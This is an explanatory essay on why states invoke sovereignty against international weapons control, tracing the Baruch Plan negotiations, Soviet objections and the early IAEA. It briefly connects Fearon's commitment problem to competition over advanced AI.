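# Sovereignty objections to international control of weapons, and what they mean for proposals to govern advanced AI

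## What sovereignty means and why states invoke it over weapons

Sovereignty is a state's legal authority to decide for itself within its territory, bound only by rules it has accepted. International control of a weapon is any arrangement in which a body outside the state owns, licenses, limits or inspects the technology. Since the 1930s governments have discussed such control for technologies including bombers, atomic energy and autonomous weapons. They have refused, weakened or left most of the schemes, usually citing sovereignty. Governments now raise the same objection to proposals for an international authority over advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

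People who argue about sovereignty often mean different things by it. *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (Krasner, 2001) distinguishes four uses of the word. Interdependence sovereignty is a state's control over what crosses its border. Domestic sovereignty is a government's authority over its own population and its ability to exercise that authority. Vattelian sovereignty, named after an eighteenth-century Swiss jurist, is the exclusion of outside authority from the state's territory. International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states as an entity that can make treaties. A state can have some of these without the others.

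For weapons, the Vattelian and international legal senses matter most. A government defends its Vattelian sovereignty when it turns away foreign inspectors. If it signs a treaty to admit them, it uses its international legal sovereignty to give up some of its Vattelian sovereignty, and Krasner sees nothing irregular in that as long as nobody coerced it. So the claim that a treaty "violates sovereignty" doesn't settle much without knowing what the state would hand over, to whom, and whether it could take it back.

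### Consent, the Charter and the veto

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. In *Sovereignty*, a review of a book by Krasner, Goldsmith describes the conventional view among international lawyers that this requirement rests on sovereignty. To consent, a government normally signs the treaty and then ratifies it under its own constitution, often after a vote in the legislature.

In an intergovernmental body, the member states keep control of decisions, usually through consensus, a veto or the right to opt out. On wars and weapons, for example, the UN General Assembly can only make recommendations, which governments may ignore. A state that joins a supranational body consents once to its authority, and the body can then bind that state without its consent to each decision. The European Union works this way in much of its business. If a large enough majority of governments, together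 with the European Parliament, adopts a rule on phone chargers, the governments that voted against it must still apply it.

Three provisions of the United Nations Charter of 1945 supply most of the legal vocabulary states use to refuse international control of weapons. Article 2(1) founds the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members". Article 2(7) bars it from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except when enforcing measures against threats to the peace. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence" after an armed attack, until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. These articles give only limited support for refusal. Article 2(7) restricts the UN but does not stop states from accepting inspectors by treaty. Article 51 covers the right to fight back but does not mention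 a right to any particular weapon. Article 26 makes the Security Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments, though it must submit them to the members.

The Security Council has supranational power over most states. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, every UN member agrees to carry out the Council's decisions, which include economic sanctions and military action. But a decision on anything beyond procedure needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, including those of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), so any of the five can veto it by voting against it. A member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is trying to settle it peacefully, but not when the Council votes on enforcement, so a permanent member can veto action against itself. The other states cannot remove the veto on their own, because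 Article 108 requires all five to ratify any amendment to the Charter.

### What a state can give up

International control comes in degrees, and a government that rejects one may accept another. The degrees below are ordered by how much decision-making power a state transfers, from least to most.

| Concession | What the state accepts | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | It declares what it holds or plans to build | Some secrecy, though its own word remains the only evidence |
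| Inspection | Outsiders check the declaration, if need be on its soil | Control over who sees its sites |
| Limits | A ceiling or a ban on numbers, types or uses | The freedom to set its own level of armament |
| Licensing | It needs permission before it builds or runs a facility | The power to go ahead on its own judgement |
| International ownership | An outside body owns and runs the dangerous plants or materials | Possession, and with it most of the chance to cheat quickly |
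| Monopoly of force | Only an international force may hold the weapon | The means to defend itself with that weapon, whether against a neighbour or against the force |

States can manage reporting, inspection and limits through an intergovernmental body, because each has agreed to the terms in advance. Licensing and stronger controls require an outside body that can refuse a state permission, and that body starts to become supranational. The American Baruch Plan of 1946, for atomic energy, was near the strongest end of this range. The UN Charter stops well short of a monopoly of force. Under Article 43, members lend the Security Council national troops on terms that each member negotiates and ratifies.

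The order ranks steps by how much decision-making moves outside the state, not by how hard each step is for a given state to accept. A closed society may accept a cap on its missiles more readily than a visit to the factory, while an open one may prefer the visit. Treaties also combine steps, because under a limit without inspection each side has to trust the other's figures.

### Five objections

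"Sovereignty" in a diplomat's speech usually stands for a more particular worry. Five of them recur.

The secrecy objection is the fear that inspection will reveal military or commercial secrets. To confirm that a building holds no forbidden weapon, an inspector has to see what it does hold. This trade-off between transparency and security also exists outside arms control. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, describes Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders underrated the Japanese forces, and Japan might have got better terms by correcting them, but explaining how it planned to win would have lowered its chances of winning.

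Other governments complain that the rules are unequal because they bind some states and let others keep their weapons or their lead. A rule can do this even if it treats every state alike on paper. A ban on further testing, for example, restricts a state that has not begun testing far more than one that has finished. Governments also object to having an unequal say, including in the UN, whose Charter affirms sovereign equality in Article 2 but gives five states permanent seats on the Security Council in Article 23.

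States also invoke self-government, the claim that decisions about a nation's defence must be accountable to its own voters and bound by its constitution. This claim dominated the American fight over joining the League of Nations after the First World War. Brookings' *The Sovereignty Wars* (2017) sorts the questions in that fight under authority (whether the country would remain an independent republic), autonomy (whether it would keep its freedom of action) and influence (whether it could still shape its own destiny). A state that gives up some autonomy may gain influence over other states' weapons. Ratifying a treaty is also an act of self-government by the legislature, so the objection is strongest where an international body can later make new rules that no national legislature has seen.

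A related doubt is whether democracies can keep long commitments when public opinion changes. In a study reprinted in *International Law and International Relations* (Simmons and Steinberg, 2006), Kurt Taylor Gaubatz found that military alliances between democracies lasted longer than mixed alliances or those between non-democracies. This is somewhat reassuring for arms treaties, though they require a state to restrain itself before its rivals rather than help its friends.

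The enforcement objection concerns who judges a violation, who punishes it, and whether anyone may veto the punishment. A veto lets a powerful violator escape, but without one a state may be condemned by a majority made up of its enemies. The facts can also be unclear. Abram and Antonia Chayes, in another article in the same collection, argue that many departures from treaties are not deliberate cheating. Whoever judges violations therefore needs discretion, which a suspicious government does not want to grant.

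The last objection, the security objection, is that a rival could cheat and gain a decisive lead while one's own state is still bound by the agreement. It depends heavily on the speed of breakout, a fast move from compliance to a forbidden capability before others can react. Of all the objections, it has the most developed theory behind it.

### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. One reason states sometimes fail to reach it, according to Fearon, is the commitment problem. Even a bargain that is better for both sides can fail because at least one of them will have a reason to break it later and no authority exists to stop it.

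He illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers mutual peace to an open gunfight. Both would gain from agreeing to peace, but without a sheriff neither can credibly promise to keep it. Repeated dealings often sustain cooperation, but they don't help here, because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly is killed and cannot retaliate.

In the formal version, let *p_f* be a state's chance of winning if it attacks first and *p_s* its chance if it is attacked, and let *c_A* and *c_B* be the costs of war to the two states. No peaceful division enforces itself once

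*p_f* − *p_s* > *c_A* + *c_B*,

that is, once the advantage of striking first exceeds the combined costs of fighting. Fearon doubts that this extreme case has caused many wars. Even in July 1914, he notes, leaders did not reason in quite that way. He thinks it likelier that first-strike advantages shrink the range of workable bargains and so make other quarrels more dangerous.

His second case, a rising power, needs no surprise attack. Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose that the thing in dispute is worth 1 a year and that both states value next year at 0.9 of this year, so that having all of it for ever is worth 10. War costs each side 1. State A would win a war this year with probability 0.4, but from next year with probability 0.7. If B fights now, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. A permanent split of 45 to 55 in B's favour would give B 5.5 and A 4.5, and A can expect only 3 from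 war. Both prefer the split. But next year A will be strong enough to demand 80 per cent, since B could then do no better by fighting, and B knows this today. Even if A hands over everything in the first year, B ends up with 1 + 1.8 = 2.8. So B attacks. Fearon's general condition is

δ*p₂* − *p₁* > *c_B*(1 − δ)²,

where δ is the weight on next year and *p₁* and *p₂* are A's chances now and later.

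Neither state in this story is mistaken about the other, and neither is especially greedy. B fears the peace terms it would have to accept, not a later attack.

Fearon was writing about war, so applying his argument to arms agreements extends it. In an arms agreement, the bargain is mutual restraint, and a state breaks it by building the weapon, which is known as breakout. Two governments may both prefer a world in which neither builds a weapon to one in which both do, and still refuse the treaty because each can see that the other may later gain by leaving it. Calling the rival trustworthy does not solve this problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, extends the argument to AI. It argues that commitment problems add to the risk of a pre-emptive war as one state nears superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field.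 This claim is derived from the model, and no actual case supports it yet.

The theory also suggests that a rising state can have reason to limit the sources of its own new strength, for example through an arms treaty, because doing so removes the motive to attack it. Fearon finds that bargaining over a source of power, such as strategic territory, leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer would cause a jump in one side's military chances. If the same holds for weapons, states should find it easier to agree on gradual cuts to a large arsenal than on giving up a weapon when a few copies could decide a war. Powell (2006) adds that disputes over supposedly indivisible things are better understood as commitment problems, which may apply when a government declares that its sovereignty cannot be divided.

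### Sovereignty costs

Guzman (2003) lists three ways states can make their promises more believable: a formal treaty instead of a looser understanding, compulsory dispute settlement, and monitoring. Each makes a violation more damaging to the state that commits it, but also requires states to concede something to outsiders. Measures that address the security objection therefore tend to strengthen the objections about secrecy, self-government and enforcement.

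The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal call what states give up in this way "sovereignty costs". The lightest is an unwelcome result in a single case. A heavier one is the loss of authority over a whole field of policy, and the heaviest is outside interference between a state and its own citizens or territory. Agreements on weapons can quickly involve the heavier costs. In Abbott and Snidal's account, states want the benefits of binding law but resist its costs. They do not necessarily avoid it, but they often settle for "soft" law, in which the duties are vaguer or less strict, or no independent party interprets them. Soft law is easier to agree on, and it leaves room to adjust when nobody knows how a technology will develop.

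George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, in an article that Simmons and Steinberg also reprint, accept that states mostly comply with their treaties. But they argue that much of this compliance comes from treaties that require little more than the parties would have done anyway. A weapons agreement that every state signs and keeps may therefore have left out any limits that states would have found hard to accept.

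### Krasner's argument, and how to spot a pretext

Krasner gives grounds for caution when governments plead sovereignty. He calls the system of sovereign states "organized hypocrisy" because rulers affirm the norm of non-intervention but break it when power or interest gives them reason to. Every major peace treaty from Westphalia in 1648 to Dayton breached the model in some way. Some breaches are voluntary. Rulers sign human rights conventions that expose their conduct to outside scrutiny, or they make contracts in which each gives up some autonomy on condition that the others do the same. An arms treaty is a contract in this sense. Other breaches happen because a strong state threatens a weak one or dictates to it.

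The objection can still be sincere. Krasner grants that much of international politics fits the sovereign model well, and in a later essay, the Belfer Center's *Recognition*, he allows that norms matter because they usually serve leaders' interests and would be hard to replace. Scholars of "international society" go further and treat sovereignty as a norm that makes states what they are. Weak states also have good reason to mean what they say, given the history of stronger states imposing on them. The Latin American republics championed non-intervention in the nineteenth century, and the United States did not formally accept the principle until the 1930s. But Krasner's evidence shows that an appeal to sovereignty cannot explain a refusal on its own, because the same governments waive the principle elsewhere.

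A practical way to test whether a sovereignty objection is sincere is to remove the term the state objects to and see whether its position changes. If a government rejects a treaty because foreign inspectors would enter its military bases, other parties could offer the same limits with satellites instead of inspectors. If the government then signs, or starts to bargain seriously over the remaining terms, its objection was probably sincere. If it raises a new objection each time one is resolved, it was probably using sovereignty as an excuse to keep the weapon.

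The test can mislead in both directions. A government that sincerely objects to inspectors may still reject a text without them, because it also sincerely fears that its rival will cheat. Or a government may sign the amended text because the amendment removed its substance, the pattern that Downs and his colleagues describe. Governments also bargain, and Fearon stresses that they have incentives to misrepresent how much they care, so a government that says "never" in one round may accept the term in the next in exchange for concessions. Its conduct elsewhere is also useful evidence, for instance whether it demands from others the inspections it refuses at home. Often nobody ever proposed the amended text, so the test yields no result. The remaining evidence is in archival records, which sometimes show officials telling each other in private which term they could not accept and why.

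## Plans to internationalise bombers and atomic energy, 1932 to 1949

At the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in February 1932, the French delegation proposed to reserve the heaviest bombers for a force under the League of Nations. It also wanted large civil aircraft under international control, because a state could convert airliners into bombers. A treaty that banned only bombers would have favoured the country with the largest civil fleet.

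Several governments objected, for different reasons. Britain and the United States wanted neither an international force nor outside control of their airlines. Britain's draft treaty of March 1933 banned bombing from the air except for police operations in "outlying regions", which in practice meant the empire. Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden to have an air force, demanded equal rights and walked out of the disarmament conference in October 1933. France would not reduce its own forces without a guarantee against Germany.

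Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) suggest in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that these aviation schemes may be the closest parallel to the attempt after 1945 to put atomic energy under international control. Civil and military uses overlapped even more for atomic energy than for aircraft.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In December 1945, four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the Soviet Union agreed with the United States and Britain to set up a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The General Assembly created it in January 1946 without a dissenting vote. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US Congress, the Soviet Union accepted that the Commission should proceed by stages mainly because the Western powers accepted that it should answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The stages and the veto became two of the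 main disputes of the next three years.

The Secretary of State appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American position. The committee turned to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal electricity and development agency. One of them was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The consultants' work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

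The consultants first looked for a way to make inspection work, but they concluded unanimously that inspection alone would not be enough, because most of the steps from uranium ore to a power station also lead to a bomb. If governments run the mines and plants themselves and promise not to make weapons, an inspector learns very little from finding a plant in operation. He has to establish at every step what the operators intend to do with the product, since no single checkpoint is reliable enough.

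Barnard and colleagues cite an estimate that inspecting a single diffusion plant, a factory that separates out the kind of uranium used in bombs, would take 300 people. The inspectors would have to read the meters, question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants expected such scrutiny to be about as obnoxious to Americans as to anyone else. They also doubted that able scientists would take a job looking for bad faith. Without such scientists, the inspectors would fall behind and be unable to search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

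Finally, the consultants argued that a government that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a reason to start its own secret programme. A control system that leaves dangerous plants in national hands creates this suspicion, and the secret programmes that follow destroy the system. This is the security objection, and the consultants thought that more inspectors would not resolve it.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own and run everything the report classed as "dangerous": the mining and refining of uranium and thorium, the plants that separate uranium isotopes, the reactors that make plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could carry on "safe" activities under licence, such as running small research reactors and producing radioactive materials. This would make inspection much easier, because if only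 the Authority may mine uranium, a national uranium mine is a violation whatever its purpose. Other governments would also have time to respond, since a country that has only ore still has much to do before it can build a bomb. Running the plants would also give the Authority's staff interesting work and keep them at the forefront of atomic science.

The line between safe and dangerous activities depended partly on denaturing, a speculative technique of mixing reactor fuel with another form of the same element so that it could no longer explode. The consultants relied on it to class power stations as safe, though they admitted that a large enough effort could reverse the process. Doubts arose as soon as the report came out on 28 March 1946. By 9 April a Department of State press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), announced that General Leslie Groves, who had led the wartime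 bomb project, had convened its leading scientists to assess how much safety denaturing gave. Denaturing never worked as hoped, and without it the Authority would have had to run the power stations too, or inspect them closely. Either would have intruded much more deeply into national economies.

Nothing could stop a government from seizing an Authority plant on its own territory, so the consultants wanted the plants spread among countries in what they called a "strategic balance". Suppose five powers each host one of five similar plants. If one power seizes its plant, everyone knows at once that it has broken the treaty, because it has no innocent reason to do so. Each of the other four can then take over the plant on its own soil before the first has built an arsenal. The protection comes from the warning and the equal starting position, so it needs no international army. But it requires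 plants in all five countries, and in 1946 every large one was in the United States.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for a plan that others had already published. The version he presented to the UN Commission on 14 June 1946 kept the plan's international authority but made several changes.

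Acheson and Lilienthal had described their scheme as a warning system. If a state broke the rules, the others would find out in time to decide for themselves how to respond, possibly by going to war. Baruch thought this was too weak. He proposed a treaty that listed violations, such as making or possessing an atomic weapon, and set penalties for them. He also proposed that the Security Council veto should not apply to decisions on sanctions. The Acheson and Lilienthal groups unanimously opposed sanctions, apparently because they thought them politically unworkable at the time. Wu reports that General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz, two of the country's most senior officers, also had doubts, but Truman sided with Baruch.

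Baruch also retreated from international ownership of the mines after objections from Americans, the first such objections to change the plan. Mining executives had lobbied him, and an adviser on his team argued that a country would never hand over a mine that produced uranium only as a by-product of something its economy needed. His speech gave the Authority "dominion" over raw materials, a vaguer word than ownership. The later American papers left mining in national or private hands under international control, with the Authority owning the uranium and thorium once produced.

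On a third point, the stages, Baruch changed less than some accounts suggest. Zaidi and Dafoe count a survey of Soviet resources, to come before the United States gave up anything comparable, among the central elements of his plan. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales 2026), a retelling from the Los Alamos laboratory, lists among his changes the rule that American disarmament would begin only after the plan was in force. Both features were already in the consultants' March version, which made control of raw materials the Authority's first task. Acheson's covering letter explained that the United States need not stop making bombs when it proposed the plan, or even when the new agency opened. The government would set the date later in light of its own security. Even this gentler version asked other states to open up before the United States disarmed.

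### Gromyko's counter-proposal

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would pass its own laws to punish violators. Meanwhile, two committees would work out how to exchange scientific information and ensure compliance. Gromyko rejected any weakening of the veto.

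Only one country had bombs to destroy, so the first step required the Soviet Union to give up nothing it had. The proposal also contained no means of verification. Joseph Nogee, a historian whom Wu quotes, concluded that it was only a few principles, with the details of control left deliberately vague, rather than a plan. Still, the proposal had a logic. If the bomb was the danger, existing bombs should be destroyed first, and a government without any could reasonably ask why it should admit foreigners to its territory while its rival kept building more.

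### If the process stopped halfway

Each side judged the other's plan by what would happen if it collapsed before the end, and this is easy to work through.

In the American order, as Acheson's committee described it, the United States would release information at four points. During the negotiations it would disclose enough for others to judge whether the plan could work. It would give the Authority most of the remaining science when the Authority came into existence, industrial know-how when the Authority was ready to run plants, and the design of the bomb last. Physical control would move in a similar sequence, from raw materials to production plants to explosives. Suppose the process breaks down after the Authority has surveyed the world's uranium and received the science, but before it has taken over any plants.

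If the Soviet sequence broke down after the three months, the bombs would be gone but the committees would not have agreed on inspection.

| | American order, stopped after the uranium survey | Soviet order, stopped after the bombs are destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| The United States has given up | Scientific information, and secrecy about its own ore | Its entire stock of bombs |
| The United States still holds | Bombs, plants, industrial know-how, bombers and overseas bases | Plants and know-how, with which it could build bombs again |
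| The Soviet Union has given up | Secrecy about its uranium, and probably about much of its territory and atomic work | A promise not to build bombs, which nobody can check |
| The Soviet Union still holds | Its army and scientists, and the science it has received | Its army, its secrecy and whatever atomic programme it has |

Under the order of steps the United States proposed, the Soviet Union would have carried most of the risk. The United States also faced some risk, since scientific information cannot be taken back. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped country as much as one year out of five. But the Soviet Union would have revealed where its uranium was, and so possible targets for bombers, while the United States still had the bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe quote Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, who made this criticism in 1946. He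 said the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its science and American ignorance of its uranium, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue with the plan.

Moscow would have gained little if the plan had stopped at a later stage. Even after the Authority took formal ownership of the American plants, all its plants would have been in the United States until it built others elsewhere. The consultants meant this to reassure American readers, since the United States would keep its advantage if the system broke down. The report was public, so Soviet officials could read the same passage.

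The Soviet sequence would have shifted the risk to the United States, which would have destroyed a weapon it increasingly relied on in exchange for an unverified promise. The United States would have kept its plants and could have built more bombs, but it would first have had to discover that the Soviet Union was cheating.

Both columns show Fearon's commitment problem, since each plan required one side to make concessions first. A simultaneous exchange would have been fairer, but the concessions were of different kinds. A country can replace bombs it has scrapped, but it cannot hide its mines again once inspectors have seen them. An earlier American draft, from December 1945, allowed a new stage to begin before the previous one had finished, but the final plan went back to strict steps.

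The Commission's reports gave the Commission itself the power to declare a stage complete, and the United States could usually count on ten of its twelve votes. So even if the two sides had agreed on a timetable, the Soviet Union would have had to trust a majority it regarded as hostile to decide when the Americans had to disarm.

### The Soviet objections

Gromyko told a committee of the Commission in July 1946 that his government could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". He had four kinds of reasons.

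Baruch's request for an exception to the great-power veto drew the most attention. Soviet delegates treated the unanimity of the great powers as the foundation of the United Nations, and without it a Western majority could have ordered sanctions, or a war, against the Soviet Union. The Americans were badly placed to call this objection unreasonable, because their own government had insisted on the veto when governments drafted the UN Charter in 1945. The US administration had refused to let anyone send American forces into action without its consent, and it did not believe that Congress would ever agree to such a power.

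Several Americans thought the exception to the veto was not worth having. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if a great power broke the treaty and began to build bombs, the others would be free to act, and a UN vote would not decide whether they went to war. They were probably right about the most important case, the Soviet Union, because sanctions against it would have meant war with or without a veto. The exception would have had more effect on smaller states, since it would have stopped a great power from using its veto to protect a client state. But Baruch had told the American public that the exception was essential, which left him little room to give it up.

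Gromyko said that the inspection proposals could not be reconciled with the sovereignty of states. The Soviet concern for secrecy was real, whatever other motives lay behind the objection. The war had devastated the Soviet Union, and the historian Adam Ulam, whom Wu cites, argued that its rulers counted Western ignorance of its condition among their best assets. Inspectors would have seen how weak the country was. They might also have found its atomic sites, which some American generals and commentators were openly talking about attacking preventively. But no American government could have accepted a ban it could not verify. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have given Washington enough information without appearing to Moscow to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

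The Soviet position softened slightly. By 1947 Soviet delegates would accept periodic inspections of declared plants, but not inspectors permanently stationed in the country. The majority replied that this amounted to checking records, and that the Soviet text offered almost no protection against secret plants. The majority also shifted its position in its second report, of September 1947, which made 21 proposals on inspectors' powers and their limits. It suggested that searches of suspected secret sites require a warrant, issued by a domestic or international court on probable cause. This was a serious attempt to make inspection compatible with national law, but it did not change the Soviet response.

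International ownership provoked the strongest language. Gromyko called the idea "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and said that it would lead the control body to interfere in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, a phrase from Article 2(7) of the UN Charter. This objection had particular force in a planned economy, because a foreign body would have decided where reactors stood and who received fuel, decisions that the Soviet state reserved for its own planners. The majority tried to narrow the Authority's discretion. The Authority would hold uranium as a trustee for all the member states, and it would need each host country's agreement on where to put a plant. The treaty itself would fix the principles for distributing plants and stockpiles, so that the Authority could not favour anyone. These limits dealt with the fear of arbitrary decisions, but they could not satisfy a government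 that did not want an outside owner. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, received no comparable power to own the industry.

The last objection was about inequality. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the transition. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any international authority would in reality be American. He had some reason to think so, because the United States and its friends had a majority in every UN body that would have supervised the scheme, and Americans had nearly all the relevant experience. Spreading the plants would have corrected part of this imbalance, but only at the end of the process, if it got that far.

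### Reluctance in Washington

If Gromyko had accepted the plan, it would also have needed approval from the US Congress, where many members opposed sharing atomic information. In December 1945, while the Secretary of State was negotiating in Moscow, Senator Arthur Vandenberg and others repeatedly asked Truman to assure them that he would release no atomic information until adequate safeguards existed. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada followed early in 1946. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee agreed to confirm Baruch without a hearing only after Baruch promised in writing that there would be no disclosures without safeguards and no agreement without the consent of Congress.

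The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in July 1946 during the UN talks, put much of this into law. It moved the American programme from the army to a civilian commission, which its supporters thought would look less warlike abroad. It also created "restricted data", with severe penalties for passing it to a foreign power. The Act barred the exchange of information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards were in place. Even Britain, a partner in the wartime project, lost its claim to American help.

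The Act left room for international control. Under one section, the terms of any international arrangement that the United States joined with the approval of Congress or the Senate would override conflicting parts of the Act. Wu reads this section as a possible sign of good will, but thinks the secrecy clauses probably led other countries to doubt it. Both readings are fair. In practice, the Act made the staged disclosures depend on Congress as well as the president, so a Soviet official negotiating in 1946 had to ask whether Congress would honour the later ones.

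The bomb had also become harder for the United States to give up. The US Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, while the Soviet Union had kept large forces in Europe. Vannevar Bush, a scientific adviser who supported international control, warned that if the United States gave up the bomb in a single step, the Soviet Union would be the stronger military power. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others could not arm against it.

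Few people knew how small the American arsenal was. The United States had about seven atomic bombs in January 1946, when a committee of military planners was working on the assumption of 196. Many people also expected the American monopoly to last. Groves had said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, although Bush and the chemist James Conant had estimated in 1945 that it would need three or four. If the US government believed Groves, it had little reason to hurry into an agreement.

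### The vote and the deadlock

On 30 December 1946 the UN Commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Commission could only make recommendations, and its report went the next day to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place the December vote in the Security Council. Baruch had been anxious for Moscow to take the blame if the talks failed, and the lopsided vote made that more likely. He and his staff then resigned.

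The Council could not agree, and in March 1947 it sent the matter back to the Commission, which considered twelve Soviet amendments and accepted none. In one debate, the Soviet delegation wanted the text to require the "destruction" of atomic weapons. The American delegate answered that the real danger was the nuclear material inside them, which someone could put into new bombs. The delegates could not agree on what "destruction" meant, because the definition depended on whether control or disarmament came first.

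The second report passed in September 1947 with ten votes in favour and the Soviet Union now voting against. The third, in May 1948, declared an impasse. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution to approve all three reports. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan in the autumn by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but its endorsement was not binding. The Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb that August, almost exactly when Bush and Conant had estimated it would.

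### Was agreement possible?

Zaidi and Dafoe think that several causes were each enough to produce the failure. Stalin committed himself to a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima and was unlikely to accept foreign inspectors on any terms. American leaders either gave tepid support to giving up the bomb or opposed it. Even governments that trusted each other would have found the strategic problems of stages and inspection hard to solve, and these two were already in dispute over Poland, Germany and Iran. Zaidi and Dafoe think better-informed policymaking would probably not have changed the result. They consider instead much larger departures from history, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or an equal balance of forces between the two powers.

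Wu (1972) gives American conduct more weight. She faults the US government for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed to accept it. Oppenheimer said something similar in 1948, in a passage that Summerscales reprints. He called Soviet non-cooperation an essential part of the explanation for the failure, but insisted that Americans still had to ask why they had not succeeded. Elsewhere he described the Baruch Plan as a negotiating position rather than a basis for agreement.

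The accounts disagree less than they seem to. Wu mostly asks whether the United States negotiated well, while Zaidi and Dafoe ask whether good negotiation would have been enough. It is quite possible that the United States handled the talks badly and that better handling would have failed too.

Some of the offers seem to have been more sincere than others. The consultants who wrote the March report seem to have believed in it. Baruch's motives are less clear. The historian Shane Maddock has suggested that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda, while others stress his vanity and his wish to protect the United States if the Soviet Union cheated. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration as a whole had given up hope and was negotiating for the sake of appearances. They also cite historians who believe that Moscow never expected Gromyko's proposal to succeed. Gromyko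 said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

That remark is strong evidence because it comes from the man who presented the Soviet offer, but it is a recollection. The Soviet records are also thinner than the American ones, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge, so historians know much more about American doubts than about Soviet ones. Stalin could have wanted the bomb and also sincerely feared inspectors, so his determination to build one does not show that the Soviet objections were pretexts.

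The majority partly tested this by softening its terms on inspection and ownership. The Soviet Union still refused, which suggests that those concessions did not address the main obstacle. Nobody tried similar concessions on the veto or the stages. The United States never offered to drop the clause on sanctions, or to stop making bombs on the day the treaty came into force. Given what historians now say about Stalin, he would probably have found another reason to refuse. But Congress might well have rejected such a treaty first. Because the Soviet Union refused so early and so publicly, American senators never had to vote on the plan.

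## The IAEA, Euratom and the failed European army, 1953 to 1965

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had atomic bombs, and American officials no longer thought that inspectors could establish whether a superpower had hidden part of its stock. David Fischer, a long-serving official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) who wrote its history, describes a belief in Washington that further talk of nuclear disarmament was pointless. Governments turned to less demanding schemes. Some pooled civil nuclear material, while others, beginning with a French proposal in 1950, would have pooled soldiers or missiles.

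### Eisenhower's fuel bank

In his *"Atoms for Peace" Address Before the General Assembly of the United Nations* on 8 December 1953, US President Eisenhower (1953) invited the governments "principally involved" to give uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles to an international agency. Fissionable material here means the enriched uranium and plutonium that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. The agency would guard the material and allot it to peaceful uses such as electricity and medicine.

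Each government would decide how much to deposit, and the agency could weigh a deposit without entering a weapons factory. Eisenhower thought a great virtue of the plan was that it could start without the quarrels over worldwide inspection. The plan kept the storage function of the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 but dropped the ownership of mines and plants.

The plan's effect on the arms race was doubtful. Suppose a country has 100 units of bomb material, makes 20 more a year and deposits 5. Its stock still grows by 15 a year. To shrink it, the country would also have to limit production, and its rivals would want inspectors to confirm the limit. *Looking back* (Fischer, 1987) lists such a freeze, monitored by the agency, among Eisenhower's longer-term aims. But in May 1954 the US government told Moscow that it had not intended the proposal as a measure to control atomic weapons.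 Bechhoefer and Stein, who had both advised the American negotiators, point out the contrast with Eisenhower's speech in *Atoms for Peace* (1957).

The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, answered that peaceful reactors would add to the world's supply of bomb material, and he again asked for a ban on atomic weapons first. He was right about the reactors, and Fischer quotes an American official, Gerard Smith, who had to explain to his Secretary of State that Molotov was the better informed of the two. When the Soviet side asked how the United States proposed to stop the spread, Smith and his colleagues could answer only that "ways could be found".

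Negotiators scaled back the bank in stages. In November 1954, while the Soviet Union was refusing to take part, the United States suggested that the agency act as a clearing house, which would arrange transfers between countries without holding any material. In July 1955 the Soviet Union joined the negotiations and promised 50 kilograms of uranium-235, and the Americans partly returned to the idea of a bank. The founding Statute, which a conference of 82 states approved in October 1956, allows either a bank or a clearing house. Under Article IX, members may offer the amounts of fissionable material they "deem advisable" and may keep it in their own stores until the Agency asks for delivery. The Agency must distribute its own holdings so that no country or region has a large concentration, and the Statute's definition of "staff" expressly includes guards. Bechhoefer and Stein suggested a depot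 on an island, where the staff could dump the material into the sea if someone tried to seize it.

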